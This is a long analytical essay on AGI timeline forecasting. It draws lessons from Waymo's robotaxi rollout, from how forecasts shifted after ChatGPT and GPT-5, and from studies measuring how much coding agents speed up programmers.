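Ridership grew even faster for a while. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, a doubling about every five months. At that rate Waymo would have reached a million a week by early 2026, but the next doubling took at least ten months. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) said in February that the company was on track for a million by the end of the year, but in December UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still gave the figure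 as "more than 500,000". The service also isn't yet much of a business. Hong (2026), *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

The safety record is much stronger. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58). These are the company's own figures, but Quartz (2026) notes that crash reporting is compulsory and that some of the underlying research, including work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review. The comparison covers only the kinds of road where Waymo mostly drives, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

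In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, which the state called "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them.

### Christiano's bet

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, at 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and at under 50% by 2018. He lost, and the first service he thought might count toward the 10 cities was Waymo's in Phoenix, in 2022.

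In 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject and had given too little weight to the experts' doubts, which reflected obstacles they couldn't easily put into words. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology and the law were by then mature enough that the date of the tenth city depended largely on chance.

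He also denied that there had been wild optimism. Most people in technology had told him that even odds were too high, and the three he consulted who worked on driverless cars thought the idea was crazy. He attributed the reputation for optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. This seems too generous to the industry, because Ford, Lyft and General Motors all gave dates. But his account is a good reason to separate what a chief executive promises from what the engineers expect.

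When a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast, he guessed that in two and a half years, around January 2026, people would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He added a year if the service had to cover more than half of each city's commutes. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, but riders in the newest four needed an invitation. One of the ten was Orlando, which isn't among the 50 largest cities. Nashville is, and it opened to the public in April, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. If a city counts only once anyone there can download the app and ride, Waymo reached its tenth in August at the earliest, because it opened Dallas to everyone on 4 August and Houston on 20 August (Waymo, 2026).

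So his second forecast was off by months and his first by about three years. The second question was easier because a driverless service existed by 2023, and he had to estimate only how fast it would spread.

### Why the last failures take so long to remove

A visitor at a demonstration sees only a few miles of driving, so a car that completes 99% of its ten-mile trips without a mistake would impress nearly everyone. That car would still make a mistake about once every 1,000 miles. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in the cities where it operates have a crash that injures somebody about once every 265,000 miles, and one that causes a serious injury about once every 4.8 million. If every mistake caused a crash, the car would have to improve 265-fold to match people on the first measure and nearly 5,000-fold on the second. Most mistakes are harmless, so the true gap is smaller, but it can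 easily be a hundredfold for a car that looks finished in a demonstration.

Small error rates add up over a long task, as they did in the 20-step errands. The chance of finishing is each step's reliability raised to the power of the number of steps, so 100 steps are much less forgiving than 20:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

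Someone watching single steps can barely tell the first row from the last. But the customer cares about the whole task, which fails nearly two times in three in the first row and one time in a hundred in the last.

Going down one row means cutting the failure rate tenfold, and each cut tends to need a fresh round of work. Engineers see the common failures every day, and early on, one repair removes a large share of the total. The remaining failures come from a great many rare situations, each responsible for a tiny share, so a repair that takes just as long removes far fewer failures. If each tenfold cut took two years, going from 90% to 99.99% would take six. Nearly all the visible progress would come in the first two years, and a forecaster who assumed that pace would continue would expect a service far too soon.

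Rare failures are also slow to measure, which is an example of Narayanan's speed limit. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one before its makers could be 95% confident of beating that rate, because a fleet with the human crash rate would still have a 5% chance of getting that far without one. Showing that the fleet was ten times safer would take over 140 million miles. A large change to the software makes the old miles weaker evidence, and simulation helps only with situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

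The closed freeway lanes are an example of these rare situations. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and roadworks make the map wrong overnight. In June 2026 the company recalled about 3,900 robotaxis that could drive past ramp-closure signs or between the cones of active works. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars nonetheless entered closed lanes after 1 October, three of them on 9 November, three days after Waymo had tightened its limits to keep cars away from closures. Problems with school buses have also persisted. Federal investigators are looking at cars that passed stopped buses, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

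At 500,000 rides a week, 11 incursions in about six weeks is roughly one per 270,000 rides. The rate per freeway trip was higher, since many rides don't use a freeway. Nobody was hurt, but California still closed the freeways to Waymo. Probably few, if any, demonstrations have been judged by that standard.

### Should the delay lengthen AGI timelines?

Driverless cars provide an argument for longer timelines. People saw a car do most of a driver's job, assumed the rest would follow soon, and waited about another decade for a service. AI systems can now do most of the work in many jobs in demonstrations, and people could be making the same mistake about them. Christiano accepted part of this argument. He thought the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than academic benchmarks suggest, and he expected the same gap throughout machine learning.

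How much a forecaster should lengthen AI timelines depends on whose mistake they are correcting. Christiano gave slightly better than even odds that driverless service would reach ten cities within seven years, and it took about ten years, or 1.4 times as long. Lyft's founder predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and after ten they still don't. Correcting a five-year AGI forecast for Christiano's error stretches it to seven years, while correcting for the Lyft founder's error more than doubles it, to over ten. Both corrections are probably too large for AI in general, because people remember driverless cars for being late. Christiano reported that his other AI predictions had overestimated progress about as often as they had underestimated it.

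Losing a bet at even odds is also fairly weak evidence about the method behind it. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 had trusted two approaches equally, one that gave the ten-city prediction a 60% chance and a sceptical one that gave it 25%. The first put the chance of failure at 40% and the second at 75%. After July 2023, the forecaster's trust in the first approach should have dropped from 50% to about 35%. That justifies giving the sceptical approach more weight, but not relying on it for every question.

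Christiano reached roughly that conclusion. He kept roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He had much more to go on than with cars because he had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI. Also, people working on driverless cars had thought 30% by 2023 was too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% by 2033 was too low.

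Regulation is one of several reasons to think that cars were an unusually slow case. Infobae's *Los robotaxis de Waymo continúan su expansión* (2026) explains that some states require one permit to run driverless cars and another to charge passengers, and Waymo got permission to charge in San Francisco only in August 2023. But Arizona had welcomed driverless cars since 2015, and Waymo still didn't open in Phoenix until 2020 and stayed there for years. Regulation can better explain why one city came after another than why the first came so late. It also depends partly on the technology, as the freeway ban shows.

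Hardware also constrains driverless cars. A car has to carry its own computer and decide in a fraction of a second, so its makers can't run a much larger model, as a laboratory can in a data centre. A chip that draws 36 watts uses under 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours of driving, but a hundred such chips would use about two thirds of it. These limits may partly explain the long wait before 2020, though less for Waymo, which accepted expensive cars full of sensors, than for Tesla, which wanted a car cheap enough to sell to the public. Hardware slows expansion too, because a company has to build, charge and clean every extra car, whereas it can copy software immediately.

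The consequences of errors matter most. Yudkowsky's point that a car good for 99% of situations is almost worthless doesn't apply to a programming tool that is right 99% of the time, because a programmer can run tests and try again. In the 100-step example, suppose a test catches every mistake and the system gets one more attempt at each failed step. At 99% reliability, it fails both attempts on only one step in 10,000, so its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 99%, the same gain as from two tenfold cuts in the error rate.

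The test has to be good, however. If it misses one mistake in ten, the chance of finishing is about 90%. The chance is even lower if the second attempt tends to repeat the first one's error, which is likely when the system has misunderstood the task. Christiano thought it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as driving. The arithmetic supports him for code with good tests, but less so for a program whose faults appear only after months in use.

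### Work that resembles driving

The comparison with driving is closest for work in which mistakes do harm before anyone can catch them. Anaesthetists and air-traffic controllers work under these conditions, and so does an AI agent that moves a client's money or changes a live computer system without asking. A human supervisor with only a second or two to step in is little help. By contrast, a lawyer can read a draft contract before anyone signs it, and a program can check some mathematical proofs. In such work, people can use a system profitably long before it is reliable enough to be left alone.

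AI research includes both tasks where a failure is minor and tasks where it is very expensive. Writing the code for a small experiment is much like other programming, and a failed run wastes some computing time. A training run that takes months and hundreds of millions of dollars allows few retries. Judgments about which small-scale results will hold in such a run are harder to check than code, and a mistake may not show up until the money has been spent.

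The record of driverless cars should therefore affect some timelines much more than others. AGI includes the unforgiving jobs, so a forecaster who has allowed no time for the last few tenfold cuts in the failure rate should move its date later. Automated Coder includes far fewer of these jobs, so driverless cars give little reason to move its date. This difference matters a great deal on the research-first view, because AI that had sped up its own research could then help with the unforgiving jobs too. It would still need to find the rare failures, and for jobs in the physical world some of that work would have to happen in real time. A second job like driving would be a useful test. If AI went from a convincing demonstration to unsupervised service in that job in two or three years, it would seem much more likely that the ten years cars took reflected something specific to cars.

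## Two launches: ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-5 in 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT online for free on 30 November 2022, although developers had been paying to use similar models for some time. Most people could try it the day it was first shown, unlike driverless cars, which impressed the public years before most people could ride in one. Many forecasters shortened their timelines over the following year, and many lengthened them again in 2025, the year OpenAI released GPT-5. It is hard to tell how much of either change the products justified, because a launch combines news about the technology with news about its packaging, price and popularity.

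### What was new about ChatGPT

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text a user typed. Users needed skill in writing that text, called a prompt, to get good results. ChatGPT, which ran on a model from the improved GPT-3.5 series, answered plain questions in conversation.

Five days after ChatGPT launched, Leong (2022) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* The forecaster Peter Wildeford replied that, as he understood it, GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did if the user put in more effort, and that the much more accessible interface was new. Geoffrey Miller, who teaches psychology, agreed and added that the public was now paying far more attention.

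The model had also improved, though nobody in the thread knew by how much. One participant had tested OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model, released about a week before ChatGPT, and found it slightly better at trivia questions than its predecessor. But the participants couldn't establish which of the two ChatGPT used. OpenAI's description of the training suggested the newer model, while the older model's name appeared in the data passing between the website and the user's browser.

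Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they would rate highly. In the comments, Oliver Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought RLHF had improved quality only modestly. He attributed most of ChatGPT's impact to OpenAI training it as a conversational assistant and making it easy for ordinary people to try. In his view, the public hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 already was, let alone later models, and found out all at once.

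Not everyone accepted that the interface explained so much. One commenter had tested whether dialogue from an earlier GPT-3.5 model could pass for human and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. The commenter admitted that bad prompts might have been to blame for the earlier result, and that possibility is hard to rule out. In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, a December 2022 post by the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, someone reported that the same earlier model failed simple puzzles about cause and effect. In one puzzle, two people throw rocks at a window, and the model has to say whether the window would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. When another commenter later tried the puzzles on the earlier model, it solved the window puzzle but failed a different one.

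The size of the audience was new. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to a Reuters report that a commenter posted under Christiano's piece. About 13 million people visited each day that month, more than twice as many as in December. The UBS analysts couldn't recall a faster rise by any consumer internet app in 20 years.

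Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT's adoption with the spread of household technologies such as electricity and microwaves. Extending the trend in those technologies to 2022 suggests that a new one would take about eight years to reach 10% of Americans. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans weekly. The comparison is rough because the older figures count households rather than individuals. ChatGPT was also free, and in April 2025 only about 5% of its users had a paid subscription. Its early growth therefore showed that people were curious and found it easy to use, but it was much weaker evidence of how much they valued it.

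For someone on the products-first side, mass demand was informative because it made one link between capability and revenue look stronger. It was much weaker evidence about how soon AI could do a researcher's job, since a hundred million people can start using a model in two months without the model getting any better.

### How forecasts moved after ChatGPT

Ten people took part in Leong's thread, but only two said whether their own timelines had changed. Miller's forecast for AGI hadn't changed much, but he now expected narrower AI to transform schools and other institutions sooner. He thought ChatGPT could do about 80% of the work in many of his students' assignments. Leong's timeline had barely changed because he had seen other language models, although short timelines had started to feel "a lot more real". Another participant worried that most people on the forum had "vibes" rather than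 timelines, and would take any frightening product as proof they had been right.

Leong's distinction between a number and a feeling is useful. A launch should change a forecast only if the forecaster learns something new from it. People who had used GPT-3 skilfully for two years already knew most of what ChatGPT showed about the technology, so they had little reason to revise their forecasts. Others could reasonably revise a lot, but they were catching up on old progress rather than learning that progress had sped up.

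Barnett described this kind of catching up. Earlier in 2022, he had offered to bet against people with short timelines. He had also tried to get GPT-3 to hold a conversation, but the results were incoherent. ChatGPT persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a much lower barrier than he had thought. In the comments, he called it a stronger update than almost anything he had seen from a language model. But he attributed the update to his "own prior state of ignorance" rather than to major new abilities in GPT-3.5.

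His new median was about 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as world output growing by over 30% in a year or something comparably significant. ChatGPT contributed to only one of the six reasons he listed. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, thought more about AI speeding up its own development, decided that companies might soon spend $10 billion or more on training, and cut his allowance for regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. The sixth reason was that nearly everyone else seemed to be shortening their timelines. He tried to correct for a bandwagon effect, which was wise, because if the others were also reacting to ChatGPT, he could learn little from their revisions that he hadn't learned from using it himself.

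One sceptic commenting on Barnett's post was unmoved because 2022 was nearly over and no GPT model could order a USB stick online. Kokotajlo replied that he expected that errand to work fine by 2024. Simple errands, at least, came later than he expected, so his record on assistants is a little worse than his later account suggests.

Much larger revisions appeared in surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the group's polls from summer 2022 and October 2023. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date came forward from 2060 to 2047, the figure RAND's review cites. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median date for automating every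 occupation came forward from 2164 to 2116.

ChatGPT came out between the two polls, but the polls can't show how much of the shift it caused. Grace and colleagues also mention broad progress in AI that year, two widely publicised open letters about its dangers, and the first government moves to regulate it. There was no poll in between, so it isn't possible to tell whether opinions moved before or after the launch. The number of respondents also rose from 738 to 2,778 as the poll expanded from two publication venues to six. This expansion probably explains little of the shift, because researchers from the added venues held similar views to the rest.

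The answers are also very sensitive to wording. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance gave a median 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a median 34 years away. That gap is wider than the 13-year shift. Both polls used both wordings, so the gap doesn't explain the shift, but it makes the shift's exact size hard to trust. The dates for all tasks and all occupations are also nearly seventy years apart, although both questions told respondents to consider only feasibility and ignore adoption.

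Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both polls, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Many of these dates were already close, so they couldn't come forward by much. The date by which respondents saw a 10% chance of machines doing everything came forward by two years, from 2029 to 2027, but that cut the wait from seven years to four. The wait for the median date shrank from about 37 years to 24. So respondents shortened the near and distant parts of their forecasts by fairly similar proportions. That looks more like a general change in how close AI felt than a response to what one chatbot could do.

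### The launch as a cause of progress

A successful launch can be evidence of how advanced AI is, and can also speed up its progress by attracting money, staff and competitors. A forecaster who learned nothing about the technology from ChatGPT might still have had to shorten their timeline for the second reason.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had been worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano replied that the public was bound to discover how good these models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. On this view, ChatGPT mostly made investment happen sooner, and its effect should be measured by how much money it brought forward and by how long.

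Christiano asked Habryka how much the world would invest in AI in 2023, and Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought investment varied by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of products accounted for half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT would be 8 to 20% of this amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years.

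Christiano was then happy to accept the $10 billion, since it came to only 2 to 5% of the total. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

He didn't show how he converted money into weeks, but a simple calculation gives similar results. If spending on AI doubles every year, a permanent increase of 2% makes it reach any given level about 10 days sooner, and an increase of 5% about 26 days sooner. If spending doubles only every two years, those figures double. They are smaller if some progress would happen regardless of spending. The result also depends on total investment. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was inflated and guessed that the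 biggest companies would together invest about $50 billion. If the true total was $100 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be a 10% increase, and spending that doubles every year would reach any given level about 50 days sooner.

Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and so would have perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. He was most worried that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing laboratories, were now competing.

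There may also be an effect in the other direction. Christiano argued that holding back techniques like RLHF lets people underestimate AI for longer, so progress is slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* similarly argues that competitors would have rushed to catch up whenever somebody released a system equivalent to ChatGPT. If that release had come later, they would have had more computing power and better background technology.

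These are all guesses, because nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT. But even Habryka's upper figure is under four months. Unless that figure is about ten times too low, the investment ChatGPT attracted can't justify bringing an AGI forecast forward by three years or more. Nearly all of such a revision has to come from what the forecaster learned about the technology from the launch, which depends on how much they already knew.

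### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

By August 2025 forecasters had much better measures of capability than in 2022, and GPT-5's release gave Ryan Greenblatt an occasion to check his forecast against them. He forecasts when AI will be able to do all of AI research and development. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability for the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Splitting this into date ranges makes the change clearer:

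| AI can do all AI research and development | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% |

Greenblatt's probability for the earliest range fell by ten percentage points, and his probabilities for the other two rose by five each. By Bayes' rule, this means he treated the year's evidence as a little over half as likely if full automation comes before 2029 as if it comes later. His median moved about a year later from the start of 2033.

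Most of his evidence came from time horizons. At the start of 2025 he had thought it quite possible that companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and make larger training runs work well, which might have produced a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability by August. Progress was fast but fell short of that. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term. This speed-up could have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to something like the old pace.

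Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in about four years, around August 2029. He thought it would probably take about two more years to automate research engineering, and then another three months to a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. Together, these figures put full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033. To have a good chance of full automation by 2029, AI would need to master month-long tasks by about the start of 2028. This would require the horizon to double every 96 days, which he gave a 25% chance.

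He saw one reason to raise his forecast for 2033. Horizons had kept growing on or above the old trend, which made it less likely that progress had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. But he decided that the lack of an unusually fast year outweighed this.

GPT-5 itself contributed a little. It was one of several models with much larger training runs than GPT-4, and none of them had produced a very large jump. Greenblatt also suspected that OpenAI hadn't built GPT-5 on a model with much better pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. If so, OpenAI probably expected more pretraining to bring weaker returns than more reinforcement learning.

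One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might not have been trying to launch its most impressive model. It may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model that could, cut into Anthropic's profits with low prices, and avoid alarming the public while it worked on something better.

This objection can make a large difference to someone judging by the launch alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a short timeline a 20% chance. If GPT-5 was OpenAI's best effort, a modest model might be 20% likely on the short timeline and 60% likely on a longer one, so seeing one should lower the chance of a short timeline to about 8%. But if there was an even chance that OpenAI was aiming for a cheap model, and that aim would have made a modest one 90% likely on either timeline, the forecast should drop only to about 15%.

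This objection is weaker against Greenblatt, because the trend in time horizons includes models from several companies over several years. It would undermine his revision only if all the leading companies were holding back, and by more than they used to. Another reader complained that METR's tasks and SWE-bench, a set of software problems, test only a narrow part of programming. That is a more serious problem for someone who relies on time horizons, but if that reader is right, AI was further from automating research than the scores suggested, which supports longer timelines.

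### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt's revision was small compared with the wider change in mood. In January 2026, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours described how opinion had swung over the previous year. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had caused great excitement. The head of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five years, and the head of Anthropic expected something similar in two or three. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the following year.

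Forecasters had technical reasons for the change. Many had hoped that training a model on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make it good at messier work. By late 2025 reasoning models were much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't organise an event or reliably book a flight. More than two thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time. Companies could increase that time from almost nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips to increase it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. Reinforcement learning also looked like it needed a lot of computing power, because a model can write hundreds of pages of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

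On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best available model's score had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. This contradicts a cruder story that spread outside the industry, among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a failure and showed AI progress had more or less stopped. GPT-5 could still disappoint people who expected a leap.

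Opinion reversed within weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day, and programmers were reporting that coding agents had transformed their work. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts that spring. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his median for Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's main reason was that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, both on METR's time horizons and in actual use. It also gave some weight to fast-growing revenue, and a little to researchers inside AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did.

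80,000 Hours thought that both swings had probably gone too far. By February it had also learned of weaknesses in two of the arguments for longer timelines. Epoch AI pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so the expense of long thinking times is a smaller obstacle than costs at the frontier suggest. Several researchers argued that reinforcement learning does more than make models reliable at what they could already sometimes do. Older models failed almost every software task that takes a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models were given to think, while newer ones could often handle tasks that take a person hours.

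A forecaster whose probability goes down and then up again isn't necessarily overreacting. If someone follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in a probability that starts at p add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the outcome is clear. For Greenblatt's initial 25% chance of full automation before 2029, that is about 0.19. His cut to 15% contributed 0.01. In early 2026 he put his median at about early 2031 and his 25th percentile at about mid-2028, which implies roughly 30% before 2029 and adds another 0.02. His squared changes had therefore reached about a sixth of the average total after nearly a third of the four years. Smaller changes that he didn't record would add to this, and he soon said that the new dates were slightly too early. Still, these numbers aren't evidence that he was overreacting.

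It is harder to say whether each step was the right size. A commenter pointed out that the faster trend in time horizons, with a doubling time of 125 days, implied that AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2029. This was only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had expected after GPT-5, yet his median for full automation had moved about three years earlier, from roughly the start of 2034 to early 2031. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress generally, more help from AI in its own development, and an earlier start to the acceleration in time horizon growth. Most of his revision therefore rested on judgements about later developments, which the measured trend supports only indirectly.

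The Metaculus revision looks more questionable. The expected wait grew from six and a half years to nearly eight during a year in which measured progress was at or above its earlier pace. Some lengthening was reasonable for forecasters who, like Greenblatt, had expected even faster progress. But the forecast date moved back 28 months, more than twice as far as Greenblatt moved his median after GPT-5. The two forecasts use different definitions, so this difference doesn't prove the Metaculus forecasters wrong.

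80,000 Hours suggested that AI models might have improved steadily until they became useful enough for many people to adopt them at work, which would make progress seem to jump. ChatGPT had given a similar impression in 2022, when better packaging revealed several years of progress at once. If steady improvement fully explains the apparent jump in early 2026, forecasters should have revised their expectations about products much more than their AGI dates.

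By August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their median forecasts for an Automated Coder roughly another half a year earlier, and METR's estimate for Anthropic that November also supported shorter timelines. These forecasts could share a mistake, and AGI hasn't arrived to test them. But the evidence so far suggests that the lengthening of timelines in 2025 was more of an overreaction than the shortening that followed.

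## Coding agents and how much they speed up programmers

The forecasters who shortened their timelines in early 2026 mostly cited coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that write, run and correct code with little supervision. Coding agents are more directly relevant to short timelines than chatbots or robotaxis because some of their heaviest users build AI. A better agent could speed up the engineers who train the next model, and that model could power an even better agent. This loop is central to the research-first view.

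The strength of the loop depends partly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from below 1x (a slowdown) to 4x. AI improved over that period, but much of the spread arises because researchers measured different things.

### METR's experiments

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time. The tools are long out of date, but the trial still shows that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

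METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. These savings are equivalent to speedups of about 1.2x (1/0.82) and 1.04x (1/0.96). Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer, so neither result rules out zero effect.

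METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

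An experiment can understate uplift substantially if developers withhold even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 9.6 hours each and the other two to one hour each. The ten tasks take 100 hours by hand and 78.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.27x. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured uplift will be 1.04x.

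*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, and estimates a speed-up of 20%. So the variation within METR's data gives little support for an uplift of 2x, though it can't show how much AI helped people who never signed up. Parallel work is another problem, because developers who started an agent and then turned to something else found it hard to say how long either task had taken them.

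### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In September 2025 the company asked seven researchers about early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six estimated how much it boosted their productivity: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, 16 people gave an average of about 2.5x. According to Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, technical staff estimated an uplift of around 4x "relative to zero AI assistance". That figure is a geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less weight than an ordinary average does.

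Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says outsiders can't tell what the 4x figure means. On a strong reading, AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff code, think and hold meetings four times as fast without AI. On a weaker reading, last week's work would have taken the staff four times as long without AI.

The weaker claim can be true even when the stronger one is false, because people give AI jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done. An engineer who would have drawn two graphs by hand may ask an agent for forty. Drawing all forty by hand would take twenty times as long as drawing two, but the extra 38 may be worth very little.

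Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes coding five times as fast, the week's work takes 60% of the time it used to, an overall speedup of 1.67x. Even if coding took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 2x.

Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess for April was a speedup of about 1.55x across all the work of Anthropic's technical staff and 1.75x for research engineering. If the strong version of the 4x claim were true, the author would move the median for Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years, almost entirely because AI would already be more capable than the author had thought. A well-designed staff survey could do a lot to settle this disagreement.

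### More code than software

Records of programmers' output avoid the problem of self-reports, but they don't measure time saved. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a shared program) each engineer completed. The company didn't limit AI use, so its gains were probably larger than at most firms.

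Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09x, from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't yet started, give about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. In a separate month-by-month analysis, the effect was about 1.5x after three months of use and 2x after nine.

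The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance.

AI usage figures would have been a very misleading guide to the uplift. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, which would imply a 10x uplift if it meant that developers needed only a tenth of their old effort. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose only 1.7-fold.

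The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this measure wouldn't detect code that had become harder to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced what happened further along, using more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The effect of adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrinks at each stage from typing to release:

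| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Customers seem to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four.

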